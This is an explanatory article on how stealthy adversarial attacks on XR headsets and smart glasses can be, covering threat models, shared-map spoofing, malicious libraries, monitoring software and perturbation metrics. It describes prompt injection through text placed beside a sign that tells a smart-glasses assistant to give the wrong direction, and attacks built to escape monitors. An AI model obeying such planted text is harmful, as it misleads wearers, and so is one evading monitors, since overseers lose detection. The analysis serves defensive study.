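# Stealthiness of Adversarial Attacks on Virtual and Extended Reality Perception Systems

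## How headsets perceive, and what it means for an attack to go unnoticed

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual reality, in which a headset surrounds the wearer with an artificial scene, and augmented or mixed reality, in which a device places virtual content in the real scene. XR headsets and smart glasses use cameras, motion sensors and machine-learning models to work out where the wearer is, what is around them and what to show or say about it. An adversarial attack on such a device is a deliberate change to what it senses, computes or displays, meant to mislead the device or its wearer. The attack is stealthy to the extent that people don't notice the change, or notice it without suspecting an attacker.

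Stealth is harder to judge for an attack on a headset than for an altered photograph, because the wearer, the people nearby and the device's software each receive a different version of the scene. A change that is obvious in one version may be absent from another.

### From the scene to the display

Huzaifa, Desai and colleagues (2020) built ILLIXR, an open-source XR system for hardware research. Their paper, *Exploring Extended Reality with ILLIXR*, describes how it tracks the wearer's head. Cameras photograph the surroundings, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains an accelerometer and a gyroscope, measures the head's acceleration and rotation. Head-tracking software combines the two streams to estimate the head's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Camera frames arrive too slowly to give smooth motion by themselves, so another component adds up the IMU readings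 since the last camera-based estimate to supply the poses in between.

Meanwhile, a neural network labels the parts of an eye image as pupil, iris, white or background so the system can work out where the wearer is looking. A reconstruction component merges colour and depth images into a 3D map of the corridor. The application draws its virtual content for the estimated pose. Shortly before the picture reaches the eye, the headset shifts it to match the newest pose and corrects for lens distortion and colour fringing.

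An attacker can enter this chain at any point from the corridor wall to the application, and an early error carries through to later stages. *False Reality* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in virtual reality headsets. A physical signal disturbs a sensor, the false readings disrupt a service such as head tracking, and the disrupted service distorts the wearer's perception and then their movements. In a design like ILLIXR's, the pose between two camera frames depends on the IMU alone, so a false IMU reading can displace everything the headset draws.

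Smart glasses rely more on recognisers, which are models that interpret sensor data. A recogniser may be an object detector, a gaze estimator or a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. According to *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the glasses typically do light processing themselves and send heavier reasoning to models in the cloud. The wearer hears the answer through small speakers or reads it on the lens.

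Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, model the whole device as a single function. The function takes recent observations, the system's stored state and the wearer's intent, and returns feedback, an updated state and, optionally, an action such as a reminder or a call to an online tool. The stored state complicates stealth. They note that a wearer may retry a question after a wrong answer, while a false memory can affect them long after the original observation. By then the wearer may no longer be able to check the memory against the original scene.

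### What each kind of display lets the wearer check

Jiang and colleagues note that a headset in virtual reality mode shows only the artificial scene, not the room, while the wearer stays inside the safety boundary. If a tracking error steers the wearer towards a wall, they therefore cannot see it.

Video see-through, also called passthrough, shows the real world through camera images. *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual path of a frame. The camera captures a complete image, the headset corrects it and merges in the virtual content, and the display receives the finished frame. Commercial headsets typically take 30 to 60 milliseconds to display a change in the world, though Apple's Vision Pro reportedly takes as little as 12. Because the entire feed is delayed together, the world can look stable, but the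 mismatch becomes noticeable when the wearer touches something or tries to catch it.

The picture is also worse than ordinary sight. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026) tested 24 people with the naked eye and with the Vision Pro, the Meta Quest 3 and the Quest Pro in *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough*. None of the headsets preserved normal sharpness. A person with normal eyesight can read letters at about 1 percent contrast with their background. Through the Quest Pro, and through the Quest 3 in dim light, the scores corresponded to a threshold of about 10 percent or higher. A bystander could therefore see a faint mark on a wall that a headset wearer could not.

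Optical see-through lets the wearer look at the real scene directly, with virtual content added on the lens. The wearer sees the real scene without delay or loss of resolution, as *The Role of Head-Up Display in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (2010) explains, but light from real objects shines through the virtual ones, so the basic design cannot properly hide a real door behind a virtual wall. Penner and colleagues add that lagging virtual content visibly drifts against the real scene. Both flaws give the wearer cues that video see-through can remove. Consumers can now buy glasses that place graphics in their view. Pero (2026), in *Snap’s New AR Glasses Are Trying to Beat Meta to the Punch*, contrasts Snap's $2,195 Specs, made for spatial applications, with Meta's display glasses, which mostly act as flat screens for uses such as notifications.

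Many camera glasses have no display, including half of the twelve models that Yuan and colleagues list. The wearer sees the world unaltered and hears the model's answer about it, but cannot see the image the model used. They can check the answer only against what they can see themselves, which helps little if, for example, they asked about a sign because they could not read it.

### Fooling the recogniser and fooling the wearer

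A recogniser f takes an input x, such as a camera image, and produces an output f(x). An adversarial perturbation is a change d that the attacker chooses from an allowed set D so that f(x + d) meets the attacker's goal. If any error will do, the condition is f(x + d) ≠ y, where y is the correct answer. If the attacker wants a particular error t, such as "exit" where there is none, the condition is f(x + d) = t. An attacker who knows the recogniser's internals can search for d by maximising the loss L(x + d, y), which grows as the output moves away from the correct answer.

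The set D holds the attacker's limits. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that nearly every paper they surveyed on defending against small perturbations kept the size of d, under some measure of distance, within a small bound. This bound is not a very good proxy for stealth. Shifting an image by one pixel usually changes it a great deal by these measures but is hardly visible, and two images equally far from an original can look very different. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need a change that no human could distinguish, and found no compelling case. Some of their scenarios only required the input to look innocent, and others involved no human observer.

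The standard for physical attacks is looser still. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces x + d with x + R(M(d), c), where M is manufacture (printing a pattern, for example), c is conditions such as light and distance, and R is the camera's capture of the result. Because manufacture and capture both lose detail, most attackers use visible patches, which by the survey's standard need only be "perceptible but not conspicuous".

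An attack on the wearer may involve no recogniser error. *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers overlaid false virtual objects on the real scene. The headset drew the objects exactly as the application specified, but participants mistook them for real ones and reacted markedly more slowly.

Fooling a recogniser is no evidence that an attack will also fool a person, or vice versa. A pattern that makes a detector miss a door may look to a human like dirt on the lens. A virtual sign that sends someone the wrong way may never pass through a recogniser, because the application adds it after the camera stage. An attack on the model must still escape the notice of a wearer who may be looking at the same object, and an attack on the wearer must get past any software that checks the image. The attack success rate, the share of trials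 in which an attack reaches its goal, does not measure whether the attack also goes unnoticed in this way.

### Observers and grades of stealth

Whether an attack goes unnoticed depends on which of three observers is considered: the wearer, a bystander without the device, or monitoring software that checks the scene or the display for manipulation. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on what attackers know, defines indistinguishability relative to a "distinguisher", a function that takes an input and returns one of two verdicts. A change may therefore be indistinguishable under one distinguisher but not under another.

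An attack can also go unnoticed to different degrees. A change is imperceptible if an observer cannot reliably tell it from no change, even when looking for it. It is inconspicuous if the observer could see it but does not notice it in ordinary use. It is plausible if the observer notices it but takes it for a normal part of the scene or application. It is unattributed if the observer finds it odd but blames a fault or a design choice. Gilmer and colleagues made a related distinction between an "indistinguishable perturbation", which has to match a particular original, and a "non-suspicious input", which only has to look real.

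A false exit sign shows how much the grade depends on who is looking. In workshops for *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), experts proposed fake emergency exits as an attack in mixed reality, but the researchers did not test them. A wearer using video see-through might see either a virtual sign drawn by a compromised application or a printed one on the wall.

| Observer | Virtual sign | Printed sign |
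|---|---|---|
| Wearer | Plausible if it looks solid and stays in place; unattributed if it flickers and the wearer blames the headset | Plausible |
| Bystander | Imperceptible, since the wall is bare | Plausible, except to someone who knows the building |
| Software that receives only the camera feed | Imperceptible | Present in the data, but suspect only if the software has a floor plan or similar record |
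| Software that compares the camera feed with the displayed image | Detectable as an addition, though not necessarily as a malicious one | No difference to detect |

The wearer has to read the virtual sign for the attack to work, so the sign cannot be imperceptible. An attacker can at best make it look normal. An attack on a recogniser does not have this restriction, because small marks on a genuine exit sign could in principle make a model misread it without the wearer noticing anything unusual.

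### Why people miss visible changes

The natural measure for the strictest grade is a detection threshold, the size of change that people notice at a stated rate. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the absolute threshold, the weakest stimulus that people detect half the time, from the difference threshold, the smallest change in an existing stimulus that they can perceive. People would still notice an attack just below the absolute threshold nearly half the time, so it would be hard to see but not imperceptible.

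Thresholds also depend heavily on the test. Penner and colleagues' review of research on display delay cites a system with almost no delay of its own, on which 12 participants detected lags of between 5 and 25 milliseconds. In another experiment, on equipment that already lagged by 120 milliseconds, the visual world began to seem unstable to participants at 180 to 320 milliseconds of added delay. That experiment used yes-or-no questions, which let a hesitant participant answer "no". Penner and colleagues think a forced choice between two alternatives would have given lower figures. A claim that an attack stays "below threshold" therefore means little unless the test procedure is given.

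We also can't infer much about ordinary use from a careful laboratory threshold. Penner and colleagues measured 30 people's delay thresholds and compared them with the same people's reactions to delay while catching a ball. They found no statistically significant relationship, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest one.

Unlike participants in threshold tests, headset wearers usually do not know what to look for, and two failures of attention help an attacker. Change blindness is missing a change between one view and the next, and inattentional blindness is missing something in plain sight because one's attention is elsewhere. *SwitchAR* (Wombacher, Li and Gugenheimer, 2025) used both to switch people from live passthrough video to a 3D reconstruction of the same room. None of the 20 participants noticed the switch, and they still could not detect it in a further run after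 the researchers revealed that a manipulation had taken place. The second result is the stronger evidence, since simple inattention cannot explain why people who had been warned still missed the switch.

Habit may also make attacks harder to notice. *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality* (2022) considers a wearer who has learned that every virtual chair matches a real one, and argues that a false chair becomes dangerous once the wearer acts without conscious attention. The paper does not support this scenario with measurements. In the *Is It Real?* experiments, 26 people encountered false virtual objects during everyday tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that detecting them took deliberate attention. One participant reported seeing differences only after starting to look for them, and found that constant checking soon became tiring.

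### Noticing the change and noticing its effect

An observer can detect the altered input, its consequences, both or neither. People can't hear ultrasound aimed at a motion sensor, but the wearer may feel the view drift. In *CAESAR*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a mixed reality training exercise in which one attack delays the picture's response to the wearer's actions. The wearer can't see the delayed event inside the software and experiences only a sluggish headset. With camera glasses, a wearer may instead look straight at a sticker on a sign, hear a wrong answer from the assistant and never connect the two.

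An attack can change users' behaviour even when they notice it. When Wang and colleagues put virtual obstacles in a walking route, 23 of the 26 participants went around at least one, although only 3 mistook them for physical objects. Some worried that a virtual box might be hiding a real one. Counting only the participants who were fooled would therefore understate the attack's effect.

People who notice an effect may not suspect an attack. In another of the tasks, virtual copies of toy blocks launched an advertisement when participants reached for them. Every participant set off at least one advertisement, and none suspected an attacker at first. Seven attributed it to a bug and seven to the design of the experiment. The second explanation should make readers cautious, because someone wearing a headset at home could not attribute odd events to an experiment. Zhu and colleagues report that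 users in earlier mixed reality research also often struggled to trace odd perceptions to malicious interference. Such confusion can continue after an attack ends. In the overlay experiment that *Augmenting Security and Privacy in the Virtual Realm* describes, participants later hesitated over harmless content.

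## Threat models: where the attacker enters and who could see it

Who could notice an attack depends largely on its entry point, the place in the chain from scene to display where the attacker makes a change. Anyone in a corridor can see a sticker on its wall, but people may never see a change to an image in a headset's memory. Security researchers describe these conditions in a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and of what the attack must not reveal.

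An attacker's access to a system and knowledge of it vary separately. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system's internals, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and a black-box attacker has none, though Gilmer and colleagues note that a black-box attacker may still be able to submit inputs and study the outputs. Someone who tapes a printed pattern to a wall may have studied every detail of a published model but have no access to the headset. An attacker with malicious software on a pair of glasses may know nothing about the internals of the cloud model that answers the wearer's questions.

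### Five entry points

Attacks through the physical scene need the least access because the attacker only has to put an object, a pattern or some light where the device's camera will capture it. In *Devil in the Lens* (2026), for example, text placed beside a directional sign instructs the assistant in smart glasses to give the opposite direction. Everyone present can see such text, and it also appears in any camera feed that monitoring software receives.

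An attacker can instead disturb a sensor directly, without changing the scene. *Siren Song* (2025), for example, uses sound to manipulate a headset's estimate of head pose. The attacker needs a signal that reaches the device and some knowledge of how the sensor responds. The wearer may feel the effect without sensing the signal, while a bystander might notice the signal or the equipment that produces it. Software can check the false readings only against another sensor, for instance by comparing a turn registered by the motion sensor with the camera images.

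The remaining entry points are digital. A video see-through headset sends its camera image to both the display and the recognisers. An attacker who alters the frame before the headset copies it changes both what the wearer sees and what the models receive. This requires control of the camera's firmware or of the system software that handles the camera. Bystanders cannot see the alteration, and monitoring software that receives the same frame has no clean version to compare it with unless the device has a second, independent camera. Here the perturbation must fool a model while the wearer looks at the same altered image.

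After the copy, the attacker can change the recogniser's image alone. *Elytra* (2025), a paper on securing vision systems in general, uses the term "injection attacks" for attacks that someone inserts into the digital pipeline. In the notation used earlier, it models the contest with the defender as

min over θ of E[ max over d in D of L(θ, x + d, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and E for the average over images. For each image the attacker picks the most damaging change that the set D allows, and the defender trains the model to keep the average damage low. If the altered copy goes only to the model, however, no person will look at it, and the entry point itself gives no reason to limit D to small changes. Only software that holds both copies could detect the difference.

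Finally, the attacker can change what the device draws rather than the camera images. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grey-box attacker whose application has the same rights as any other. It can read the combined view, camera frames and depth data where the platform permits, and it can draw anything anywhere at any time. It can't alter another application's content, tamper with sensor data or change how the system blends the layers. The attacker can therefore only add content, such as an arrow pointing left beside the words "Restroom is on the right". The monitoring software receives the same combined view as the wearer and can't tell which application drew what. The paper counts an attack as successful only if this software fails to detect it within a reasonable time, but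 doesn't require the attack to be hidden from the wearer.

| Entry point | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Wearer | Bystander | Monitoring software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Presence at the scene | Little for plain text, more for a pattern tuned to a model | Can see the change | Can see the change | Receives it in the camera feed, usually without an original to compare |
| Sensor | A signal that reaches the device | How the sensor responds | Feels the effect, may not sense the signal | May notice the signal or its source | Can compare one sensor with another |
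| Camera frame before copying | System software or camera firmware | The recogniser's internals or many test queries, if the change must be small | Can see the change with video see-through, not with optical see-through | Cannot see it | Has no clean frame without an independent camera |
| Recogniser's copy alone | Code that handles the image on its way to the recogniser | As for the frame before copying | Cannot see it, receives only the wrong result | Cannot see it | Can detect it by comparing the two copies |
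| Rendered output | An ordinary application, or a library inside one | How the application and its user behave | Can see anything the attacker draws visibly | Cannot see it | Can compare the camera feed with the display |

With an optical see-through headset, the camera image still goes to the recognisers and the head-tracking software, but the wearer sees the real corridor through the lens. Altering the frame before it is copied is therefore no more visible than altering only the recogniser's copy. The wearer can notice only the consequences, such as a wrong label or misplaced virtual content.

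This means the attacker no longer has to hide the perturbation from the wearer, so it can be as crude as they like. But the wearer still has an unaltered view of the scene. If the glasses label a broom cupboard as an exit, the wearer can see that the label is wrong. With video see-through, the same attacker could also add an exit sign to the image.

### Changes that everyone can see and changes that only one person can see

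Everyone present can see a physical change, such as a sticker, whether or not they wear a device. The attacker has to rely on nobody caring about it, and one suspicious caretaker can remove it. It also stays behind as evidence and affects any vulnerable device that passes.

A digital change may be visible to the wearer alone or to nobody. It can target one person, follow them from place to place and disappear afterwards. Other people can't see it, but they can expose it by accident. For example, if a wearer asks a companion about a virtual exit sign, the companion will see a bare wall. If the attacker alters only the recogniser's copy of the image, a companion can't expose the change this way because neither person sees anything odd.

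In remote collaboration, the user's companion is not in the same room. Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues (2025), in *Just stop doing everything for now!*, linked two HoloLens 2 headsets so that people in different places could handle the same virtual objects. They note that an attack might alter one user's environment without affecting what the others see. In one of their attacks, an invisible box around a shared object blocked the pointing ray that users select distant objects with, so the object looked normal but did not respond. Another attack placed a larger invisible box over a region of the room.

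Participants generally recognised attacks specific to mixed reality, such as the box over a region, less often than attacks modelled on familiar computer threats, such as one that moved a different object from the one they had grabbed. They blamed technical glitches, their own mistakes or miscommunication with their partner. Collaboration thus adds another innocent explanation to the faults and design choices that a lone wearer might blame. Participants knew that attacks might occur and had to spot them as part of the task, so people without a warning would probably do worse.

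### False objects in a shared map

Some digital changes reach many users at once. Multi-user augmented reality depends on a shared state, a common map of visual landmarks and virtual objects that is usually stored on a company's servers. To place an object, a phone or headset uploads camera images of the spot, motion readings and sometimes satellite coordinates. When another device uploads matching images, the server returns the object and the device draws it in place.

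Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *That Doesn't Go There*, attacked this process with an unmodified application and an ordinary user's rights. They pointed a phone at a photograph of a desk on a computer monitor and placed a virtual object on the pictured desk. The server stored the object as though the phone had been in the room, and a visitor to the real desk then saw it. On Google's Cloud Anchor service, this worked in 56 of 96 attempts across six locations. Successes ranged from 1 in 16 attempts in a garden, where legitimate users also struggled, to 16 in 16 at an outdoor barbecue. The attack still worked in 48 of 96 attempts when the real location contained things missing from the photograph.

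Anyone using the application at that spot can receive the false object, but people without the application won't see it. A user who asks a companion whether the object is real may therefore be misled, because a companion using the same application could confirm that it is there.

The same trick works in reverse. By showing the phone a photograph of a place where someone else had left a virtual object, the researchers retrieved that object remotely in 76 of 96 attempts. The object's owner sees no change.

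Slocum and colleagues describe one variant as "more stealthy". The attacker includes a trigger, such as a marked piece of paper, in the original scan and later puts the same trigger in the real location. The object is meant to appear only when the attacker wants it to. It appeared in 78 of 96 attempts (81 percent) with the trigger and about half the time without it, compared with 58 percent for the ordinary attack. The trigger therefore made the attack more reliable but did little to hide it. All these trials used phones and measured whether the object appeared, not whether a person found it suspicious.

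Who can mount such an attack depends on the service's rules. Google's Geospatial service uses a map that only trusted contributors can build, and the researchers tried only to retrieve objects there. Mapillary, a street-mapping service owned by Meta, accepts uploads from the public.

### What platforms let applications read and draw

Headset makers used to keep camera images from applications. According to UploadVR's *Meta Support Page Suggests Quest's Passthrough API Is Imminent*, only the system software on the Quest 3 and Apple's Vision Pro received raw images, and applications got derived data such as hand positions and a 3D mesh of the room.

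Meta now lets applications with a camera permission read the forward-facing colour cameras on the Quest 3 and Quest 3S, according to its *Passthrough Camera API Overview*, updated in April 2026. UploadVR's *Quest passthrough camera API now shippable on store* reports that developers can publish these applications on Meta's store. Applications on Android XR, Google's headset operating system, can also request the outward-facing camera much as they would on a phone, according to UploadVR's *Android XR will give developers passthrough access*.

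These interfaces let an application read camera images but not rewrite the frame that the headset shows the wearer, so an ordinary application can't reach the camera frame before it is copied. It can alter its own copy, but a malicious developer gains little from fooling a model inside their own program. An attack is more plausible from a third-party library inside a legitimate application. Meta's camera sample code sets up separate outputs for a live preview and for image processing. A malicious library that handled only the processing output could in principle alter the image the model receives and leave the preview unchanged.

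The copy also shows less than the wearer sees. Meta gives its maximum resolution as 1,280 by 1,280 pixels and says it doesn't cover the whole passthrough view. The wearer can therefore see an object near the edge that is missing from the recogniser's image, and monitoring software that relies on the copy would miss it too. The copy also leaves out virtual content, which applications have to capture through a separate interface. Software that compares the real scene with the displayed one would need both sources.

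Applications have much more freedom to draw, and the boundaries inside an application are weak. Cheng (2025), in *Toward Safer Augmented Reality*, built five attacks between an application and a library it includes. One places bait on top of an advertisement so that clicking the bait activates the advertisement, and another uses a transparent object to erase a visible one. Cheng tested platforms from Google, Apple, Microsoft and Meta, and augmented reality in the web browser. Every platform allowed at least three of the attacks.

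An application can also imitate a sensor attack. In their mixed reality testbed, Zhu and colleagues altered the camera position and orientation values that the platform supplies to applications, which made the scene jitter or drift without any change to the hardware or underlying system. A wearer could hardly tell this from interference with the motion sensor by the symptom alone.

An attacker who controls an application needs a further step to reach the system software. Meta (2023) explains that any Quest owner can turn on developer mode, install applications from outside the store and use a command line, but that this does not give them root access, meaning full control of the device. The same article describes a vulnerability in the Quest 2's VR Runtime, system software that processes requests and shared memory from untrusted applications. Such a flaw could help an attacker with ordinary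 rights gain the deeper access needed to change the shared camera frame.

### Running unapproved code on Ray-Ban Meta glasses

Smart glasses offer outside developers fewer ways in, but *Hacking the meta ray-ban smartglasses* (pamoutaf, 2026) describes how a security researcher ran her own program on a borrowed pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The owner's phone controls the glasses and installs a component that lets developers' applications communicate with them. Up to firmware version 126, the glasses did not verify that this component came from Meta, so she used a phone she controlled to substitute her own. The glasses have no screen, and her program beeped to report its progress.

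The researcher pamoutaf's program had the rights of an ordinary application, and she was still looking for a way to gain more when her access disappeared after about five days. She suspected that she had been careless or that Meta had looked into her activity and patched the flaw. Version 127 introduced a signature check. Arntz (2026), in *Researcher bypassed Meta smart glasses' safeguards to run her own code*, explains that the phone passed along a file containing the setting for this check. The glasses did not verify that the file was unaltered, and she was able to turn the check off.

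This makes it realistic to assume that an attacker who already controls the paired phone can run code on the glasses. But an attack on perception needs access that the research did not establish. Arntz notes that it did not demonstrate access to the camera or to stored recordings, let alone altering an image on its way to a model. There is little other public work to compare it with. *Defense Through Offense*, by Baz and Guzu, reported a vulnerability in Meta's first generation of smart glasses and described public security work on such devices as minimal.

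### Whether an attacker with deep access needs a subtle change

Gilmer and colleagues ask whether a motivated attacker would choose a subtle perturbation over a cruder attack that involves no machine learning. In their best-known example, an attacker could knock over a stop sign instead of subtly altering it so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking it over takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle, while the alteration takes expertise to design and may fail on the real system.

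For headsets, the objection grows stronger the more access the attacker has. An attacker who controls the system software could probably rewrite the recogniser's answer as well as its input. If they could put the word "exit" on the display themselves, they would have no reason to compute a tiny change d that makes f(x + d) come out as "exit". An attacker who controls only the recogniser's copy of the image could replace it with a photograph of another corridor. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes that the model gets it wrong, so there is no perturbation for an observer to detect.

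One reply is that attackers may be able to write to the input but not to the output. This is true of someone who can only alter the physical scene or disturb a sensor. The reply is weaker for digital attacks, because ordinary applications on current platforms have nearly the opposite access: they can read camera images and draw on the display. A compromised camera component would give an attacker the required access. So would a library that handles only images, although a library often shares its host application's permissions and could then change the output too. A study that relies on limited write access should therefore name the component that the attacker controls.

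Attackers have more reason to target the input when the recogniser runs off the device. Malicious software on the glasses or phone can't reach inside a cloud model, but it may be able to change the image the model receives. It might also change the answer on the way back, which would be enough to mislead the wearer but not to alter what the model does elsewhere. Road to VR's *Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Get Massive Utility Boost* covers VisionClaw, an independent project that connects the glasses to an autonomous AI agent and lets the wearer shop on Amazon by looking at an object. A false image could make such an agent order the wrong thing, whereas a false spoken answer would leave the order unchanged.

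The shared-map attacks have the same structure. Slocum and colleagues could not edit the map on the companies' servers directly, so they gave the service false camera images. The images were visibly false. One showed the keyboard and the border of the monitor, but the service accepted it because it tolerates differences between honest users' pictures. Being unable to reach the recogniser gives an attacker a reason to alter its input, but not a reason to keep the alteration small. It can also make a small perturbation harder to compute, because the attacker often can't inspect the model.

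Attackers who want to evade monitors do have a reason to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues grant that an attack that is harder to distinguish may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. They regard this as an advantage, not a requirement, because an attacker who can't find an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one. pamoutaf's five days of access suggest how useful longer access might be, though Meta would have been reacting to unapproved code, not to an altered picture.

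Whether a change counts as subtle depends on the monitor. Software that compares two copies of a frame bit by bit will detect changes that no human could see, while software that only looks for contradictions in meaning may miss a large but plausible edit. Neither helps much if the attacker controls the system software and can send the monitor a clean copy of the frame.

Among the digital entry points, requiring a perturbation to be imperceptible to people makes the most sense when the attacker alters a video see-through frame before it is copied, because the wearer is the person who could notice the change. However, the camera interfaces on current headsets do not let applications alter frames at that point.

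### How practical the attacks seem outside the laboratory

Developers' opinions are a rough check on these assumptions. For *From Perception to Protection* (2025), Cai, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 23 professional XR developers for about 90 minutes each and showed them examples from seven categories of attack. The developers gave the attacks a median practicality score of 6 out of 7.

The developers were less convinced by attacks on perception. Five considered attacks such as manipulating perception or input technically difficult, and eight saw little motive for attacks that mainly spoil the user's experience. One of them said, "You can't really gain anything from this." Ten cited stealth and flexibility as reasons XR attacks are practical, but their main example of stealth was a wearer secretly recording other people, which is not evidence that a wearer would fail to notice a manipulated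 scene.

Cai and colleagues classify the developers' doubts about difficulty and motive as misconceptions. They argue that a threat model should assume a skilled attacker, and that military and medical uses create motives. That is sound advice for designing defences, but it doesn't show that such attacks are likely, and the developers may be right about profit for now. The developers' scores also partly reflect familiarity. They gave attacks they already knew a median practicality score of 7, compared with 5 for those they had not heard of. Before seeing the examples, they had recalled an average of 0.9 of the seven categories.

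The interviews support the threat from libraries more directly. More than half of the developers reported that people in their field rely blindly on third-party packages. One said that developers use outside interfaces "all the time without really knowing what's under it".

*Beyond the Headset* (Anjum and Mahmud, 2026) reviews 65 papers on XR security and privacy that bear on healthcare, and concludes that most attacks need few prerequisites and modest expertise. It grades the access an attack needs from none, through a user's login, to root control. Fewer than 15 percent of the attacks had high prerequisites. But the review includes attacks that infer private information from sensor data, which an eavesdropper can do without changing anything the wearer perceives, so its overall figure is weak evidence of how hard it is to alter a camera frame.

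News searches for hacked Ray-Ban Meta glasses found misuse by wearers, not attacks on the glasses. 404 Media's *People Are Modding Meta Ray-Bans to Spy On You* discusses a $60 modification that disables the recording light, and people who used the glasses to film massage workers. Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) reports that the glasses checked for a covered light only when a recording began, so a wearer could start filming and then cover the light. Meta was rolling out a fix in August 2026. In both cases the wearer deceives the bystander, and the device perceives the scene correctly.

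The searches found no reports of attacks outside research that misled a wearer or a recogniser. They covered only one product, so they can't rule out such attacks on other devices. They would also have missed any attack that its victims mistook for a fault.

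## Digital perturbations of images, 3D scans and sensor data

An attacker who can alter data inside a device has to judge which changes are small enough to escape notice. Attack software may try hundreds of versions of a single image, too many to test on volunteers, so researchers use a formula to estimate whether a viewer would notice each change. Many claims that a digital attack is imperceptible rely on such a formula alone.

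### Formulas in place of a viewer

A digital image is a list of colour values, usually from 0 to 255. If d_i is the change to value number i, the two most common measures of a perturbation d are

‖d‖∞ = max over i of |d_i| (the largest-pixel-change norm)

‖d‖₂ = √(Σ d_i²) (the Euclidean norm).

A limit of 8/255 on the first norm lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 steps. The second norm combines all the changes into one total.

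The largest change to any value and the Euclidean norm can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for recognisers, holds 150,528 values. Moving every value by 8 gives a largest change of 8 and a Euclidean norm of about 3,104. Turning a single black pixel white gives 255 and about 442. The white dot is therefore about 32 times larger than the other change by the first norm, but about one seventh as large by the second. Neither norm depends on where in the image a change falls or what surrounds it.

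Other scores try to come closer to human vision. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the original x and the altered image x′:

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)].

Here μ and μ′ are the patches' average brightness, σ and σ′ measure how much brightness varies within each patch, s measures how closely the two patterns vary together, and the small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the fraction stable. Identical patches score 1. LPIPS, a learned score, passes both images through a neural network and adds up the weighted differences between the network's internal responses. Colour-distance formulas such as CIEDE2000 adjust the distance between two colours so that pairs the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

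The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of two collections of images rather than each image with its original, so a few badly damaged images can have little effect on the score.

### The same change on a sharp screen and in a headset

The norms also leave out the display. Take a mid-grey area with the value 128 and a limit of 8/255. The attacker can set pixels to 120 or 136. Displays emit light roughly in proportion to the value raised to the power 2.2 (the display gamma), so the contrast between the two is

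C = (136^2.2 − 120^2.2) / (136^2.2 + 120^2.2) ≈ 0.14.

Here, a change of 3 percent of the numerical range produces a luminance contrast of about 14 percent, well above the roughly 1 percent at which people can read letters.

The pattern's visibility depends on how fine it is. If neighbouring pixel values alternate between 120 and 136, one light-dark cycle takes two pixels. The pattern then has 12.5 cycles per degree of the wearer's view on a headset with 25 pixels per degree, and 30 on a display with 60 pixels per degree.

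DIDSR's *Instructions on Contrast Perception Evalution on Head-Mounted Displays* define contrast sensitivity as the reciprocal of the smallest contrast a person can detect, measured separately at each spatial frequency. A pattern with 14 percent contrast is therefore visible if the viewer's sensitivity at its frequency exceeds about 7. Sensitivity peaks at a few cycles per degree, then falls to 1 at the limit of acuity, which *A Perceptual Model for Eccentricity-dependent Spatio-temporal Flicker Fusion* (2021) defines as the finest pattern visible at full contrast. Since sensitivity is several times higher at 12.5 cycles per degree than at 30, the pattern is well above the threshold in the headset and much closer to it on the sharper display, although the attacker's score is the same for both.

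The pattern may be visible even on the sharper display. UploadVR's *Cambridge & Meta Researchers Confirm "Retinal" Resolution Is Far Higher Than 60 PPD* reports that the eye can resolve much more than 60 pixels per degree.

Headset lenses help the attacker because their blur would weaken a pattern of alternating pixels before it reached the eye. Lu, Lian and Jia argue in *Display and Imaging System Sharpness Modeling and Requirement* that pixels per degree alone don't predict how sharp a headset looks, because optical blur and the shape and arrangement of the pixels also matter. In slides on the same subject, Meta (2023) advises against overusing the contrast sensitivity curve. The curve comes from plain striped patches, while real scenes have texture that can hide a pattern, though a bare corridor wall has less of it than a bookshelf and so is closer to the laboratory case.

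Enlarging the image makes the perturbation easier to see. If an attacker computes a perturbation for a 224-pixel-wide input and the headset stretches the result across 90 degrees, each altered pixel becomes a block, with about 2.5 blocks per degree. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel then drops to about 1.2 cycles per degree, which is too coarse for lens blur to hide.

None of this matters if the attacker changes only the recogniser's copy, which never reaches the display.

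### Steering a gaze estimator step by step

In *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) used a gradient-based attack on neural networks that estimate where a person is looking from a picture of the face or eyes. The attacker knows the network G and picks a false gaze direction t. The attacker then tries to reduce the loss L, the angle between t and the network's estimate, to zero.

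The software first runs the original image through the network and calculates L. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would widen or narrow the angle. It ignores how strong each effect is and moves every value by a fixed small step α in the direction that narrows the angle. Finally, it pulls back any value that has moved further than the limit ε from the original. One round is

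x_k = Clip[ x_(k−1) − α · sign(∇L) ],

where Clip enforces the limit. The software repeats the round many times and keeps the best image. With a limit of 8, a pixel that starts at 128 and receives the same instruction each time falls to 120 and stays there. Each change has a tiny effect on the answer, but the effects of thousands of pixels add up because the software has chosen them all to push the same way.

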